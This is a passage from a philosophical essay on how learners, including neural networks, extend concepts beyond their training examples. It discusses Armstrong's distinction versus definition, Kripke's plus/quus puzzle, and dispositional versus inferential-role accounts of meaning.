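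Armstrong uses *distinction* for a rule that tells members of a category from non-members in a particular environment without defining the category. An *ostensive definition* points at examples and leaves the audience to extend them, which is how children learn "dog". Plato is said to have defined humans as featherless bipeds, and Diogenes to have produced a plucked chicken in reply. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" without considering whether the chicken might be human, so he must have been relying on some other grasp of what a human is. Armstrong thinks that neural networks typically fail in new environments because they extend a distinction they have learned, when we wanted them to extend the definition.

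A steeper penalty on length makes this failure worse. Suppose that "small and black" takes 30 bits and the concept of a dog takes 1,000. Both fit every label in the first environment, so the ordinary posterior favours "small and black" by 2^970 to 1. With a weight of 10 on length, the odds are 2^9,700 to 1. The same penalty that stopped the learner from copying the labeller's mistakes also pushes it towards the shortest rule that happens to work.

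Extending a definition in stages can give a different result from extending it all at once. If the person who knows only small black dogs next meets wolves and Saint Bernards and decides that both are dogs, they may then form a concept of "dog-wolves". Someone who met all the animals together might have separated dogs from wolves as usual. One reader of the post found such order effects plausible in general but not in this example. They are easy to produce, though, with a simple learner that accepts any animal within two steps of something it already calls a dog, on some scale of resemblance. Starting with dogs at 0, it accepts an animal at 4 if it has already accepted one at 2, but rejects it if it has to compare it directly with the original dogs.

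The account relies on a natural way to extend the examples, and Armstrong grants that there could be many. Prior knowledge helps narrow the choice, since nobody learns "dog" from examples of dogs alone. People already know that living things persist from one day to the next and can change their pose, and they apply this to the first dog they meet. Similarly, a learner that knows dogs are animals has a reason to exclude a black rock, even though every label it has seen fits "small and black". But this knowledge came from earlier examples and words, which also had to be extended in one way rather than another.

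### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes any extension the correct one, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

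All the person's past sums fit both functions. If the person meant quus, the answer consistent with past usage is 5.

Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say which fact rules it out. Goodman's riddle was about which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic supposes we know everything about the person's past behaviour and thoughts, and asks what in them makes 125 the correct answer.

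Kripke has several objections to the reply that the person was disposed all along to answer 125 if asked. A person's dispositions are finite, and some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, let alone add. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 75 to 38 + 47, and if dispositions fixed the meaning, 75 would be the right answer for the function this person means. But we want to say that the person means addition and gets it wrong. Both objections rest on the point that what somebody meant determines what they should answer, while a disposition determines only what they will answer.

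Kripke also considers the reply that plus is simpler than quus. He argues that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what somebody meant, but that the sceptic denies there is any fact about what was meant. The objection applies to every prior that favours short descriptions, because even if such a prior puts most of its weight on plus, it doesn't explain what would make 125 the right answer.

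Kripke finds a solution in Wittgenstein that doesn't require a fact about the individual to determine what they mean. We say that someone means addition if their answers agree often enough with those of the community, which can correct them when they don't. This explains how a single labeller can be wrong, but it less easily explains how the whole community could be disposed to make a mistake.

### What else a dog is

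Another approach is to look at what people do with a concept besides applying it to cases. The PhilPapers entry *Inferential theories of concepts* describes a family of theories that identify a concept by its relations to other concepts, so that PLUS is the concept that plays the right role in inferences about addition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise describes concepts as tools for storing knowledge and drawing inferences. For example, someone who classes an animal as a bird can expect that it may fly off.

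For addition, a small part of this role is enough. We use "plus" on the understanding that, for all whole numbers,

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Only one function satisfies both rules. Quus fails the second because 56 quus 56 is 112, so 56 quus 57 would have to be 113, but it is 5. Someone who forgets to carry can find the mistake in a similar way, by noticing that 75 − 47 is 28, not 38.

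The alarm table works the same way. Anyone who knows what a burglar alarm is for will expect that a second sensor going off never silences it. Of the functions that fit the three rows, only OR meets this condition, so the answer for 11 is 1, even if the person who fills in the tables would write 0. The condition comes from knowing what the table is for rather than from the labels, so it can contradict them.

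Kaarel thinks of learning a new word in a similar way. To learn what a chair is, on this view, is to gain the question "Is this a chair?" along with related questions, such as whether one can sit on it or would use it for working or dining, each with its own tests. Our "dog thing", as Kaarel calls it, may have a classifier attached but is not itself a classifier. A student who has learned that it usually helps to study examples of anything abstract can notice that a teacher has misapplied the word "abstract". Mathematicians used integrals for about two centuries before anyone could define them rigorously. Kaarel suggests that they had supposed an object with certain properties existed, and that these properties turned out to identify a real one. Kaarel says it is still an open question how they knew which properties mattered.

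### Is there anything beyond the dispositions?

Someone who believes only in labelling dispositions can reply that people's answers to the further questions, such as "Can I sit on it?" and "Does it bark?", also come from dispositions, and that people get some of those wrong too. On this view, a concept's role is a larger collection of dispositions, which an ideal predictor could learn and copy, mistakes included. Kripke's sceptic can object to the two rules for addition in a similar way, by asking what shows that "all whole numbers" didn't mean only those below 57.

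Although more questions do mean more labels, answers to different questions can conflict, unlike a list of labels for one question. A labeller who calls a wolf a dog may also say that dogs are domestic animals and that this animal is wild. A predictor of the labeller would reproduce all three answers, but someone who wants to know whether the animal is a dog has to reject one of them.

In a related argument about ethics, Kaarel says that people calculating 2 + 2 are not calculating what they would conclude if they tried to work it out. Likewise, if an event's probability were just the odds at which someone would bet on it, that person could make the probability 1/2 by deciding to bet at even odds. If "dog" meant "whatever I would call a dog", a labeller unsure about a blurred photograph could make either answer correct by choosing it, and would have no reason to look again.

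A more careful version of the dispositional view says that the target is what the labeller would say in good conditions, with a sharper photograph, more time and a chance to hear objections. This allows for mistakes in the labeller's actual answers, and it gives researchers something to measure. But if good conditions are defined as whatever conditions lead the labeller to the right answer, the account presupposes what makes an answer right, which it was meant to explain. Any other list of conditions might leave some of the mistakes in place.

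Asking several people doesn't remove the problem either. If five labellers each mislabel a random 2% of photographs, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on about one photograph in 13,000. But if they all learned the same bad habit and so mislabel the same 2%, the majority is wrong on that 2% too.

The view that a concept has a role seems the better of the two, mainly because people do correct their teachers by appealing to what else they know. It also fits more easily with the position that concepts are mental representations, since a representation can be inaccurate in a way that a mere habit of answering can't. The 2011 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts describes the representational position as the default in cognitive science.

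But the view needs some limit on which inferences count. PhilPapers distinguishes local theories, on which a few inferences are enough to identify a concept, from holistic ones, on which many or all of them matter. If all of them matter, a labeller who believes that wolves are dogs has a slightly different concept from ours, and the labels are all correct by that concept. If only a few matter, somebody has to specify them, since the examples alone don't determine which they are.

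There may also be inputs for which the role gives no answer. An animal that is half wolf and half dog might pass some tests for being a dog and fail others, with nothing further to settle whether it is one. The formula for risk still requires f(x) to be 0 or 1 for that animal. If the form has no third option, the labeller will write one or the other, but on this view neither has to be correct.
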